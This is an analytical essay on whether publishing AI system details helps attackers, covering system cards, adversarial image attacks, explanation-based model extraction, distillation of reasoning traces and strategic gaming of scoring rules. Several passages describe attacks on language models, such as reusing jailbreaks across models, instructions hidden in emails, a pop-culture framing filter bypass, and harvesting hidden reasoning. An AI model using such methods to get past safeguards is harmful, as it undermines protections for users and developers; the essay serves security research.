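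The California report is closer to the view that Shevlane and Dafoe criticised. Bommasani and colleagues write that experience in computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity will not work for AI. They argue that general details of a model's risks can be public without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. Specific vulnerabilities need more care, and whoever finds one should warn the people who can fix it before telling everyone else. Because the industry is still so opaque, Bommasani and colleagues think companies could become much more transparent with little or no loss of security.

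One reply is that advance warning helps only if someone can use the time to fix the flaw, and many AI flaws have no quick fix. The California report itself gives this some support, noting that people can often reuse a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards) against other companies' models. One developer's fix would leave the others exposed, so each would need a warning.

The reply is probably right about social weaknesses, for which Shevlane and Dafoe give good examples. It is less clearly right about flaws in a product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add a filter for every user at once, though the filter may stop only the exact trick that prompted it, but a company that has released its model's weights can't force anyone to install a fix.

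A flaw may be worth disclosing even if it can't be fixed, because users can still avoid the system. For example, a hospital that learns its chatbot sometimes reveals patients' records can turn the chatbot off.

### A calculation with a delay

A hypothetical example shows why quick fixes matter. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a week on a system and 10% succeed. Publishing a flaw raises the success rate to 12%, until outsiders who read about it develop a fix that lowers the rate to 9%.

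So there are 100 successful attacks a week without publication, 120 between publication and the fix, and 90 after the fix. Each week of delay adds 20 successful attacks, and each week after the fix prevents 10. If the fix takes *d* weeks and one counts attacks over *T* weeks, publication changes the total by

20*d* − 10(*T* − *d*) = 30*d* − 10*T*.

Publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if *d* is less than a third of *T*.

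| Delay before the fix | Successful attacks in 26 weeks | Successful attacks in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| 4 weeks | 2,460 | 4,800 |
| 12 weeks | 2,700 | 5,040 |
| 26 weeks | 3,120 | 5,460 |
| No fix | 3,120 | 6,240 |

With a delay of 12 weeks, publication does harm over half a year and good over a full year. The right period to count is how long the flaw would have survived without publication. If the company would have retired the system or made the same fix itself after 12 weeks, *T* is 12 and the outsiders have only four weeks to do better.

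The result also depends on how many more attempts the publicity attracts and how many users install the fix. If publicity permanently increases attempts by 20%, there will be 108 successful attacks a week after the fix, and publication will never produce a net reduction in successful attacks. Nor will it if half the users never install the fix, because the average success rate then settles at 10.5%. More than two-thirds of users have to install it before the average falls below the original 10%.

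Telling the company first could avoid the dangerous period altogether. If the company fixes the flaw before anyone else hears of it, the success rate falls from 10% to 9% without rising first. But the company would have to find the fix promptly, without help from the outsiders who would have read about the flaw.

Finally, counting successful attacks treats them all as equally bad. That is reasonable for spam, but if one success in 10,000 could help someone release a dangerous virus, a few weeks at a 12% success rate might do more harm than years at 9%.

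### Five kinds of information

The argument for secrecy is much better for some parts of a system's documentation than for others. These verdicts are rough judgements, which experiments could overturn:

| Information | Would adversaries learn something new? | Would it help them? | Is it hard to learn otherwise? | Would the harm exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Often | Mostly with copying | Less so for expert rivals | Usually not, for security |
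| Training data | Sometimes | Somewhat | Not if the sources are obvious | Usually not, for a summary |
| Defence settings | Yes | Yes | Only if probing is slow or reveals little | Often, for exact settings |
| Known unfixed flaws | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the delay |
| Hazardous test findings | Depends on the detail | Yes, if detailed | For people without expertise | Yes for instructions, usually not for results |

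A description of a model's architecture is useful to someone who wants to build a similar model. It is much less useful to someone who wants a chatbot to write malware, who would do better to try different prompts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the basic architecture of modern models is already public. That may be less true of the details that give one company an advantage, but a company that withholds those details should say that it is protecting a trade secret.

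**Training data.** Knowing where a developer gets its data could help an attacker plant misleading text there, which is a form of data poisoning. Yet Bommasani and colleagues list poisoning as a reason for more transparency about data, presumably because outsiders could then check the sources. Both could be right. A developer can name its main types of source, and even its largest sources, without publishing when it collects from each website.

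**Defence settings** include the score at which a filter blocks a message and the phrases that trigger a human review. They are the closest thing many AI systems have to a cryptographic key, because the company can change them easily, so keeping them secret is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. Few honest users need the exact numbers. They may well want to know how often the filter blocks harmless messages, which the company can publish without revealing the threshold. The case for secrecy is weaker when attackers can find the threshold by trial and error. It is also weaker when the setting determines how the system treats people, as with a credit score, because applicants need to know the rule to challenge it, even if some would game it.

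A working method for getting past a safeguard helps attackers, so whether to disclose an unfixed flaw depends mainly on how soon someone could fix it and whether attackers are likely to find it first. A developer can often warn users without giving the method. For example, a law firm would know to keep a model away from its inbox if the documentation said, "The model may reveal confidential documents if an attacker hides instructions in an email." This warning also gives attackers a hint, but a much less useful one than the text of a working email.

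**Hazardous findings from tests.** Developers test whether their models can help with things like biological weapons, and these tests may produce dangerous instructions. Publishing the instructions would mostly help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear technology, where a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The test results are different, because governments and customers need to know that a model gave dangerous help, how often it did so, and whether the safeguards stopped it. A malicious reader might learn which model to try, but that risk is usually small if the safeguards work. If they don't work, fixing them is more urgent than deciding what to put in the system card.

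### Security sections in documentation

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, including whether they control access and watch for threats from their own staff. A company could confirm that it has these measures without explaining how they work or where they are weak.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat go further and propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that developers would update throughout a system's life. It would list the harms testers had identified, the probability of each, the safeguards against it, and the flaws the developer had fixed in each version. Every hazard would get a number, such as ASH-2025-0023, similar to the CVE numbers that identify security flaws in ordinary software. The card would also be machine-readable, so a customer could automatically refuse to install a version with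 an unaddressed hazard.

This would help defenders. A hospital's software manager could check whether the hospital's version of a chatbot included a particular fix, and two companies could be sure they were discussing the same flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that current system cards rarely mention which problems the developer has fixed. The cards also tend to omit the databases, access controls and other software around the model, where many leaks begin.

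Disclosure could also help attackers, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge. The same worry arose in 2004, when the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of telephone outages secret, fearing that they would give terrorists a "virtual road map". The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security.

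Sidhpurwala and colleagues want companies to publish a system's design, test methods and general hazards, but to share exact filter thresholds, test prompts and attack methods only through trusted channels. They justify this with the history of open-source software, which they say became more secure because openness exposed more flaws and shortened the time to fix them. Anderson's evidence mildly supports this, though reported flaws are only a rough guide to a program's security. When he was writing, Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, who should have found and reported flaws that much faster, so Linux must have made up the difference in some other way.

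A general hazard can be hard to distinguish from a method of attack, even in the researchers' own example. They imagine a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company makes its filter more sensitive to celebrity names, adds an instruction to the chatbot, and publishes a new card. The card describes the hazard as a "bypass via social/pop-culture framing" and explains the changes. Although that description sounds general, an attacker could try the bypass in a minute on any copy still running the old version. The attacker could also guess that a filter made more sensitive to celebrity names might miss questions framed around athletes or fictional doctors.

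The company could publish the hazard's number, its severity and the version that corrected it, but withhold the framing until most customers had installed the fix. It could also publish when it learned of the flaw and when it fixed it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues do not include both dates in their example, but the dates would show outsiders how long the delay was, which much of the argument depends on. They would be of little use to an attacker once the flaw was gone.

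## Experiments on what disclosure gives an attacker

Researchers can measure how much a disclosed fact helps an attacker by comparing attacks that use it with attacks that don't. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) makes this comparison for a fact that a system card could disclose in one sentence, namely whether a developer has hardened an image classifier against attack.

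An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows. Attackers can sometimes fool one by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier may then confidently call a dog a cat. Developers can harden a classifier, for example by training it to resist such pictures, but hardened classifiers tend to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the undefended classifiers in the study got 24% of unaltered pictures wrong and the hardened ones 28%.

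Fenaux and colleagues assumed that the attacker can neither inspect the target model nor practise on it. The attacker prepares the picture on a stand-in, a different model that does the same job, and hopes that the picture will also fool the target. Either model can be hardened or undefended.

The researchers gathered 190 models and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as stand-ins and the other 163 as targets. They ran nine published attacks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

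On average, attacks worked better when the stand-in matched the target. For example, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate of hardened CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 percentage points with undefended stand-ins and by 17.2 points with a hardened one. On ImageNet, the increases were 1.7 and 8.1 points. The hardened stand-in's own resistance to attack made little difference.

An attacker therefore gains a lot by matching the target. But telling the attacker whether the target is hardened may help much less, because the attacker can guess.

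### The ImageNet game

Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of models as a game to find out what the information is worth. These are the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the share of altered pictures that the target gets wrong. The attacker tries to raise this rate and the defender tries to lower it.

| Attacker's stand-in | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a hardened model |
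|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

When both sides choose without knowing the other's choice, each can exploit an opponent who is predictable. If the defender always used a hardened model, the attacker would use a hardened stand-in and get 36.41%. Against that attacker, the defender would do slightly better with an undefended model, at 34.84%. But an attacker who expected an undefended model would switch to an undefended stand-in and get 58.16%.

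The defender does best by choosing at random. Let *q* be the probability that it uses an undefended model. The attacker's average error rate is then

- 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q* with an undefended stand-in
- 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) = 36.41 − 1.57*q* with a hardened one.

The attacker will pick whichever stand-in gives the larger figure, so the defender minimises that figure by making the two equal, at *q* = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%. Both stand-ins then give the attacker 36.07%. By the same calculation, the attacker should use an undefended stand-in about 5.3% of the time. These strategies form a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomise and neither can do better by changing only its own odds.

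If the defender has to reveal its choice before the attacker moves, the attacker will match its attack to that choice. The defender can then expect an error rate of 58.16% with an undefended model or 36.41% with a hardened one, so it chooses the hardened model. Transparency therefore raises the error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%, or about one extra mistake in every 300 altered pictures.

Across the nine attacks and two image datasets, transparency hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. In the other seven it made no difference, because one side had an option that was best whatever the other did. A real attacker would also choose among the nine attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, transparency hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

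Disclosure raises the defender's error rate only slightly, and some of that increase has little to do with resisting attacks. In the ImageNet game, a hardened stand-in adds 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended models and only 8.07 to that of hardened ones. The undefended models still have the lower total error rate in that case, but only because they make fewer mistakes without an attack. If one counts only the mistakes that the attack adds, the defender should always use a hardened model, and revealing this does not raise the error rate. Doing the same with the paper's other figures eliminates the increase from disclosure in seven of the 11 cases and leaves at most 0.27 points in the rest. Total errors are still a reasonable measure, since a wrong answer does the same damage whatever caused it.

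The game also could not have shown that transparency helps. A defender who reveals its choice gives up the option of surprise and gets nothing in return, so the game could only show how much the defender would lose. Outside the game, some attackers might not bother with a system they know is hardened.

However, the game may understate what an unsophisticated attacker would learn, because both players know the whole table, including how well hardened stand-ins work. Earlier tests of these attacks had used only undefended stand-ins, and Fenaux and colleagues calculate that an attacker who did the same would do 12.58 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points worse on ImageNet. Learning that the target is hardened, or reading the paper, could prompt such an attacker to try a hardened stand-in, which would improve the attack by far more than 0.34 points.

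Fenaux and colleagues take their result as a sign of a more general conflict between transparency and security, which they suspect also exists in more complicated settings. They may be right, since a system card can reveal much more than one yes-or-no fact. But measuring how much the other facts help an attacker would take a separate experiment, and an effect of a fraction of a point on image classifiers is weak evidence about other settings.

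### Publishing the odds but not the draw

In the paper, a transparent defender must commit to one kind of model. A defender could instead publish its odds, such as "we use an undefended model 21.5% of the time", while keeping secret which model it has drawn. Fenaux and colleagues do not analyse this option, but it follows from their numbers that the defender would lose nothing by publishing the odds.

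At those odds, both stand-ins and any mixture of the two give the attacker 36.07%. An attacker who has read the announcement therefore does exactly as well as one who has to work out the defender's best odds alone.

The same is true well beyond this table. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every two-player game with a finite number of options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If *E*(*p*, *q*) is the average error rate when the attacker plays odds *p* and the defender plays odds *q*, the theorem states that

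min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*).

The left side is the result when the defender publishes its odds and the attacker responds, and the right side is the result when the attacker has to publish first. The result when neither publishes must lie between the two, and because the two sides are equal, it is the same as both. Publishing the best odds would therefore not have hurt the defender in any of the 18 cases. The losses that Fenaux and colleagues found come from revealing the defender's actual choice, not the odds behind it.

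| What the ImageNet defender reveals | Error rate against the best attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.07% |
| The odds, but not the draw | 36.07% |
| That it always uses a hardened model | 36.41% |
| The odds and the result of each draw | 41.09% |

The last figure is the average of 58.16% and 36.41%, weighted by the odds. A defender who cannot keep the draw secret should not randomise.

Random choice is one way to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to an AI safeguard such as a classifier. The odds are part of the design and can be public, while the result of the draw serves as the secret key.

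Drawing a model at random works only under certain conditions, such as the attacker getting a single try, as in this game. With many tries, an attacker could work out which model the defender had drawn. Drawing again for every picture would prevent that, but the attacker could keep resubmitting the same picture until the weaker model came up. Few developers would want to use an undefended model a fifth of the time, either. Fenaux and colleagues suggest mixing several defences instead, and the theorem applies to those too.

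### Explanations and copied models

Many AI systems also produce explanations of individual decisions. A bank's program might list income as the factor that counted most against a rejected applicant. An outsider who collects enough of these explanations may be able to build a copy of the program, which researchers call model extraction.

Milli and colleagues (2019) studied explanations that show how a tiny change in each part of the input would affect the output. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that ten answers with these explanations were enough to build a 95% accurate copy of a small digit-recognition model, compared with 1,000 answers without them. Another review, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also reports that explanations reduced the number of queries attackers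 needed.

In their review, Oksuz and colleagues point out that a successful attack using explanations does not show that the explanations helped. Testing this requires a comparison with the same attacker, using the same method and number of queries but no explanations. Many studies instead change several things at once. In one of them, by Liu and colleagues, a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older methods. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe.

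*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) made this kind of comparison by examining the components of Autolycus, an attack that Oksuz helped develop. Autolycus copies simple classifiers of tabular data using two popular explanation tools. Both tools rank the factors that mattered most, and one also gives a range for each factor, such as "income between $20,000 and $35,000".

The rankings were nearly useless to the attacker. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, choosing factors by one tool's rankings instead of at random changed the copy's agreement with the original by an average of −0.16 points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). The other tool's rankings did no better. The effects were large in some individual cases, but they went in both directions.

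The ranges helped by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on one dataset. But by default the tool sets their edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they show how incomes are distributed, not how the bank's model treats them. Attackers with similar data can calculate the ranges on their own. Magara and colleagues tried this in the 12 cases where the ranges had clearly helped, and the ranges they calculated worked as well as the real ones. On one dataset, a single example from each category was enough.

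They then built an attack that uses no explanations. It beat the original attack by about seven points on datasets with continuous numbers, such as measurements, but did 2.5 points worse on purely categorical data. If a bank removed the ranges from its explanations to prevent copying, the explanations would be less informative to applicants and this attacker would not be stopped.

The result was different when Magara and colleagues gave the attacker poor data, with examples from only about a third of the categories. The real ranges then beat the homemade ones in all eight cases, by 5.4 points on average. So the value of a disclosure depends on what the attacker already has, as the four premises suggest. The experiments covered only fairly simple models and two explanation tools. They do not overturn the results of Milli and colleagues, whose explanations came from the model itself and could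 not have been worked out from background data.

### Inferring people's data

Explanations can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This harms that person, and the harm can be serious if, for example, everyone in the data had the same disease. Shokri and colleagues (2021) showed that some explanations look statistically different for records the model has trained on. The size of the leak depended on the data and on how closely the model had fitted it.

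More recent results are similarly uneven. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the decision, such as $3,000 more income. Oksuz and colleagues report that Ezzeddine and colleagues, in a test on recordings of brain activity, raised the accuracy of such inferences from 58% to 77% by adding counterfactuals. But Pawelczyk and colleagues, using one set of credit data, could identify only about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. In several tests on two other datasets, they did little better than guessing.

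In the study closest to documentation, Naretto and colleagues examined simplified models that a developer might publish to show how a complicated one works. They found that the simplified model could reveal more about who was in the training data than the original did. A developer can limit how many questions an outsider asks a live system, but anyone can study a published model for as long as they like.

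Developers can often reduce these leaks without removing the explanations. *DeepLeak* (2026) covers 15 explanation methods. Its fixes, such as adding noise and hiding small values, reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes a trade-off between privacy, accuracy and the quality of explanations. The *DeepLeak* figures suggest that this trade-off can be fairly mild, at least for this attack.

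### Reasoning traces

A large language model's outputs are probably the disclosures most valuable to someone trying to copy it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models for less than $20, using only the public interface. They also learned the width of the models' internal layers, an architectural detail that a company might leave out of a model card.

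People who copy models now mostly use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It says the benefits are very uneven, with large gains in some abilities, and that most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data.

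The copiers particularly want the model's reasoning, which it writes before its answer. Companies can show users all of this reasoning, a summary of it, or none. Anthropic tested how much more the full reasoning helps copiers than summaries do. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to Xu Chao (许超) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the results.

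*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a similar result from OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, in which models that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries.

This is much better evidence that disclosure helps copiers than anything in the image experiments. The difference of 8.6 points on the programming test is large, and the copier cannot easily make up for it with other data, unlike the attacker with homemade ranges. It also supports summaries as a compromise, since users who get one still learn something about how the model reached its answer. But the two scores do not show how much the summaries helped the copier, because that would require the score of a copy trained only on final answers.

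Both companies have restricted access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new measures have cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how much copiers can take, and it is too early to know how much worse the copiers' models will be as a result.

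The companies give safety as a reason for the restrictions. They also have an obvious commercial reason, though Xu says Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who were paying customers.

O'Shei objects that honest users pay for the reasoning and need it. When a model works alone on a long task, its reasoning often contains the first sign that something is going wrong, and someone who can't see it may not stop the model before it deletes the wrong files. This seems a strong objection to hiding the reasoning from everyone, but it is weaker against hiding the exact wording from people the company knows nothing about.

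Anthropic has published a good deal about the defences themselves. Xu describes three layers, including a filter that wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests and a rule that stops newer accounts from editing the model's earlier context. Copiers can read this too, but Anthropic evidently judged that the description would help other developers more than it would help copiers. Without it, other models might stay less protected, and copiers could switch to one of them.

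### Evidence from model cards and system cards

None of this work describes an attacker using a published model card or system card. The experiments gave attackers a fact about a defence, a model's outputs, or explanations of individual decisions. The copying campaigns relied on false accounts, resellers and carefully worded prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators accessed its model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with it, without breaking encryption or gaining access to a database.

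This is only weak evidence that cards are harmless, because a company that can find 24,000 suspicious accounts in its records still can't tell whether a criminal has read a card. Attackers may also use a card almost without noticing, for instance by skipping a method it describes as blocked.

A developer could test how much a system card helps attackers by hiring three similar groups of testers to attack the same model for the same number of hours. One group would get the full card, another would get the card without its section on safeguards, and the third would get no card. If all three did equally well, the developer would have little reason to withhold the card. If they didn't, comparing the two groups with cards would show how much the section on safeguards helped. Developers already pay outsiders to attack their models before release, so the extra cost would be modest.

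## Systems that judge people who can adapt

The attackers in those experiments wanted to fool or copy a model. Many systems also face milder adversaries, such as loan applicants, taxpayers or musicians promoting a song, who learn the rule and adjust their behavior.

Suppose a bank gives better scores to applicants who owe only a small share of their credit limit. An applicant who pays off half her debt becomes more likely to repay a new loan, and the bank should be pleased that she knew the rule. If she instead opens a second credit card she doesn't need, her debt becomes a smaller share of a larger limit. She has broken no rule, but she is gaming the score because she is no more likely to repay. A fraudster who never intends to repay, and who imitates a careful customer to get past the bank's checks, is evading a detector. Unlike an honest applicant who wants to challenge a refusal, the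 fraudster has no legitimate use for the rule.

### A published pass mark

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out the standard model of gaming in *Strategic Classification*. They start from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by how many books their parents own, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books".

In the model, a decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and can change the features it depends on, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected will change their features only if doing so costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to judge people correctly by their original features.

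Suppose a bank wants to lend to applicants whose true score is at least 50. A loan is worth $2,000 to every applicant. Raising a score costs the applicant $800 a point and doesn't improve their ability to repay. Applicants will therefore pay for two points ($1,600) but not for three ($2,400).

| Original score | Qualified? | If the published mark is 50 | If the published mark is 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
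| 47 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 48 | No | Pays $1,600 and passes | Fails |
| 49 | No | Pays $800 and passes | Fails |
| 50 | Yes | Passes | Pays $1,600 and passes |
| 51 | Yes | Passes | Pays $800 and passes |
| 52 | Yes | Passes | Passes |

If the bank sets the cutoff at 50, it lends to unqualified applicants who raised their scores from 48 or 49, but with a cutoff of 52 it makes no mistakes, even though everyone knows the rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), by Braverman and Garg, makes this point with the same two cutoffs.

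The accuracy comes with a burden on qualified applicants, since someone with a score of 50 has to spend $1,600 to get a loan she already deserved. The bank also needs to know what a point costs, and the cost has to be similar for everyone. If a rich applicant can buy points for $400 each, he can raise his score from 48 to 52. If points cost a poorer applicant $1,100 each, she can't afford to raise hers from 50 to 52, and the bank will turn her away although she is qualified.

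Raising the pass mark also fails if points are nearly free and the scale has a maximum. At $1 a point on a scale from 0 to 100, every applicant could afford a perfect score, and no pass mark would separate the qualified from the rest. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well, but they call secrecy "not a robust solution" in general, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

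They also developed a way to learn a rule from examples that comes close to the best possible accuracy when the costs have a fairly simple structure, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, they proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong. Costs also limit spammers who are trying to evade a detector, because a message is useless to a spammer if he has to remove the link to his malware to get it through.

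### The price of opacity

A cautious bank might raise its mark to 52 and also keep the mark secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that keeping the mark secret can be worse for the bank than publishing it. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when it hides a rule minus its error rate when it publishes the same rule.

Applicants who don't know a rule still try to meet it. They ask friends who applied, or read advice online. In Germany, volunteers donated data to help reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. Applicants' guesses may be good but are rarely perfect. In the example, with the real mark at 52, small errors have these effects on qualified applicants:

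| Applicants think the mark is | Original score 50 | Original score 51 | Original score 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Pays $800 and fails | Pays nothing and fails | Passes |
| 52 | Pays $1,600 and passes | Pays $800 and passes | Passes |
| 53 | Gives up and fails | Pays $1,600 and passes | Pays $800 needlessly and passes |
| 54 | Gives up and fails | Gives up and fails | Pays $1,600 needlessly and passes |

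Applicants who guess that the cutoff is 51 are wrong about only one score, but the bank wrongly rejects everyone who started at 50 or 51. The error has a larger effect because people pay for just enough points to reach the cutoff they imagine, and so end up slightly below the real one. If many applicants start near the cutoff, a tiny error in their guess can produce many bad decisions.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that when a bank hides a rule, every applicant whose result changes would have passed if the bank had published it. Nobody can do better by guessing a rule than by knowing it, so hiding the rule only adds rejections. These hurt the bank if the applicants were qualified.

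Suppose a published rule misjudges 3% of applicants, and hiding it would change the result for 10%. At most 3% of applicants could have a mistake corrected, so at least 7% would be newly misjudged, and the error rate would rise by at least four percentage points. In general, hiding a rule makes it less accurate whenever doing so changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. Below that level, hiding the rule may help or harm accuracy, and Ghalme and colleagues found one simulated population in which it consistently helped.

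They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform, using six features that a borrower could change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and by about four points even when each had seen 4,096. With few results to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed a published rule failed the hidden one. Hiding the rule is hardest on people with few connections. One simulated applicant would have passed on her true figures, but nearly all her contacts had failed, so she changed her figures unnecessarily and failed too.

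These results depend on several assumptions. The researchers calculated each borrower's response from assumed costs instead of observing real changes. They counted borrowers as creditworthy if Prosper had given their requests a good risk grade, whether or not they repaid. They also treated every change as gaming, although some changes, such as paying bills on time, would make borrowers better risks.

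The most important assumption is that the lender raises its mark to allow for gaming and then hides it. A bank that expected its mark to stay secret would leave it at 50. If nobody found out, the bank would make no mistakes and no applicant would pay for points. But secrecy would have gained the Prosper lender little accuracy even then. An ordinary rule was right 84% of the time when nobody adapted, and the gaming-resistant rule did about as well when it was public and everybody adapted. A lender could also hide a rule safely if it knew what applicants believed about it, but secrecy makes those beliefs hard to find out.

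### When people can game a rule

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after extensive disclosure. Whether they can depends on how closely the measured features are tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

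Applied to a bank, these tests might come out as follows:

| What the bank measures | Tied to repayment? | Easy to change? | Would changing it mislead the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | Loosely | Yes, by opening another card | Yes |
| Bills paid on time | Closely | Only by paying on time | Usually not |
| Length of credit history | Loosely | No | Rarely |

The bank would have some reason to be vague about the first measure, but very little to hide the other two. Cofone and Strandburg call blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming "over-blown". Strandburg told NYU Law that the argument sometimes seemed to be "used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrets or how unexplainable an algorithm really is.

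Cofone and Strandburg's tests are more useful than their conclusion. Many systems could meet the conditions for gaming, even if those conditions are narrow, because machine-learning programs pick up whatever predicts the outcome, including many features that are only loosely tied to it and easy to change, like the books. But to apply the tests, a decision-maker has to say which feature people would change, and how. An organisation that can't do this probably has no good case for secrecy.

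An obvious compromise is to name the features but not the pass mark. This would help an applicant spot a wrong entry in her file. But if she can change her score, she may end up like the applicants Ghalme and colleagues describe, who knew roughly what to do but stopped just short of the pass mark.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government cited the risk that people would adapt when it opposed disclosing how SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) worked. The program analysed personal data to predict who might be committing benefits or tax fraud. The Ministry of Social Affairs decided in 2017 to keep its risk models secret, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. In 2018 the political party D66 drafted a motion asking the government to publish the algorithms or, if that was impossible, to allow a technical audit. Tamara van Ark, the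 responsible state secretary, strongly advised against the motion, warning that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour. The motion never came to a vote.

Van Ark was mainly worried about evasion, which is a better reason for secrecy than gaming. Suppose unusually low water use suggests that a benefits claimant doesn't live at her registered address. A fraudster who knew this could leave a tap running. But AlgorithmWatch points out that people already knew or expected many of the factors in the models, so publishing them might have taught offenders little. Low water use can also have innocent causes, such as collecting rainwater, living frugally or having a broken meter. An honest claimant could easily explain this, but only if she knew her water use had counted against her.

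The warning about offenders is also a weak objection to an audit. A confidential auditor could have checked the models without telling offenders anything.

Campaigners sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, ruled against the law behind the program. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and had not given even the judges enough information to check its description of how SyRI worked. It again argued that disclosure would let citizens adjust their conduct.

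The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and any interference with it has to be proportionate. The judges held that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to show that the interference was proportionate. Without insight into the indicators and the model, or other legal safeguards to compensate, nobody could tell whether a particular use of SyRI was disproportionate. The law also did not require the state to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Human Rights Watch (2020) said the secrecy had made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge the decision to investigate them.

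The court left open the possibility that a government could keep some fraud indicators secret if the law provided strong enough checks in other ways. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

The case for secrecy is stronger when a detector looks for serious crime and the people it catches have no legitimate interest in how it works. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method can't detect new images. OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) covers the classifier's training data, test results, intended uses and known limitations.

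Five outside experts welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), writing that the field has relied on a handful of opaque classifiers whose makers publish no model cards. One of the five, Margaret Mitchell, led the 2018 paper that proposed model cards, so she was likely to approve of the format. But the five also give specific reasons for their approval. The card shows the trade-off between missing abuse images and flagging innocent ones, which helps a platform decide when to send an image to a human reviewer.

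The card also revealed a serious weakness. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported, so it missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. If the test images are representative, the classifier protects Black children less than other children. Rodriguez and colleagues can't tell whether competing classifiers are better, because their makers don't publish the figures.

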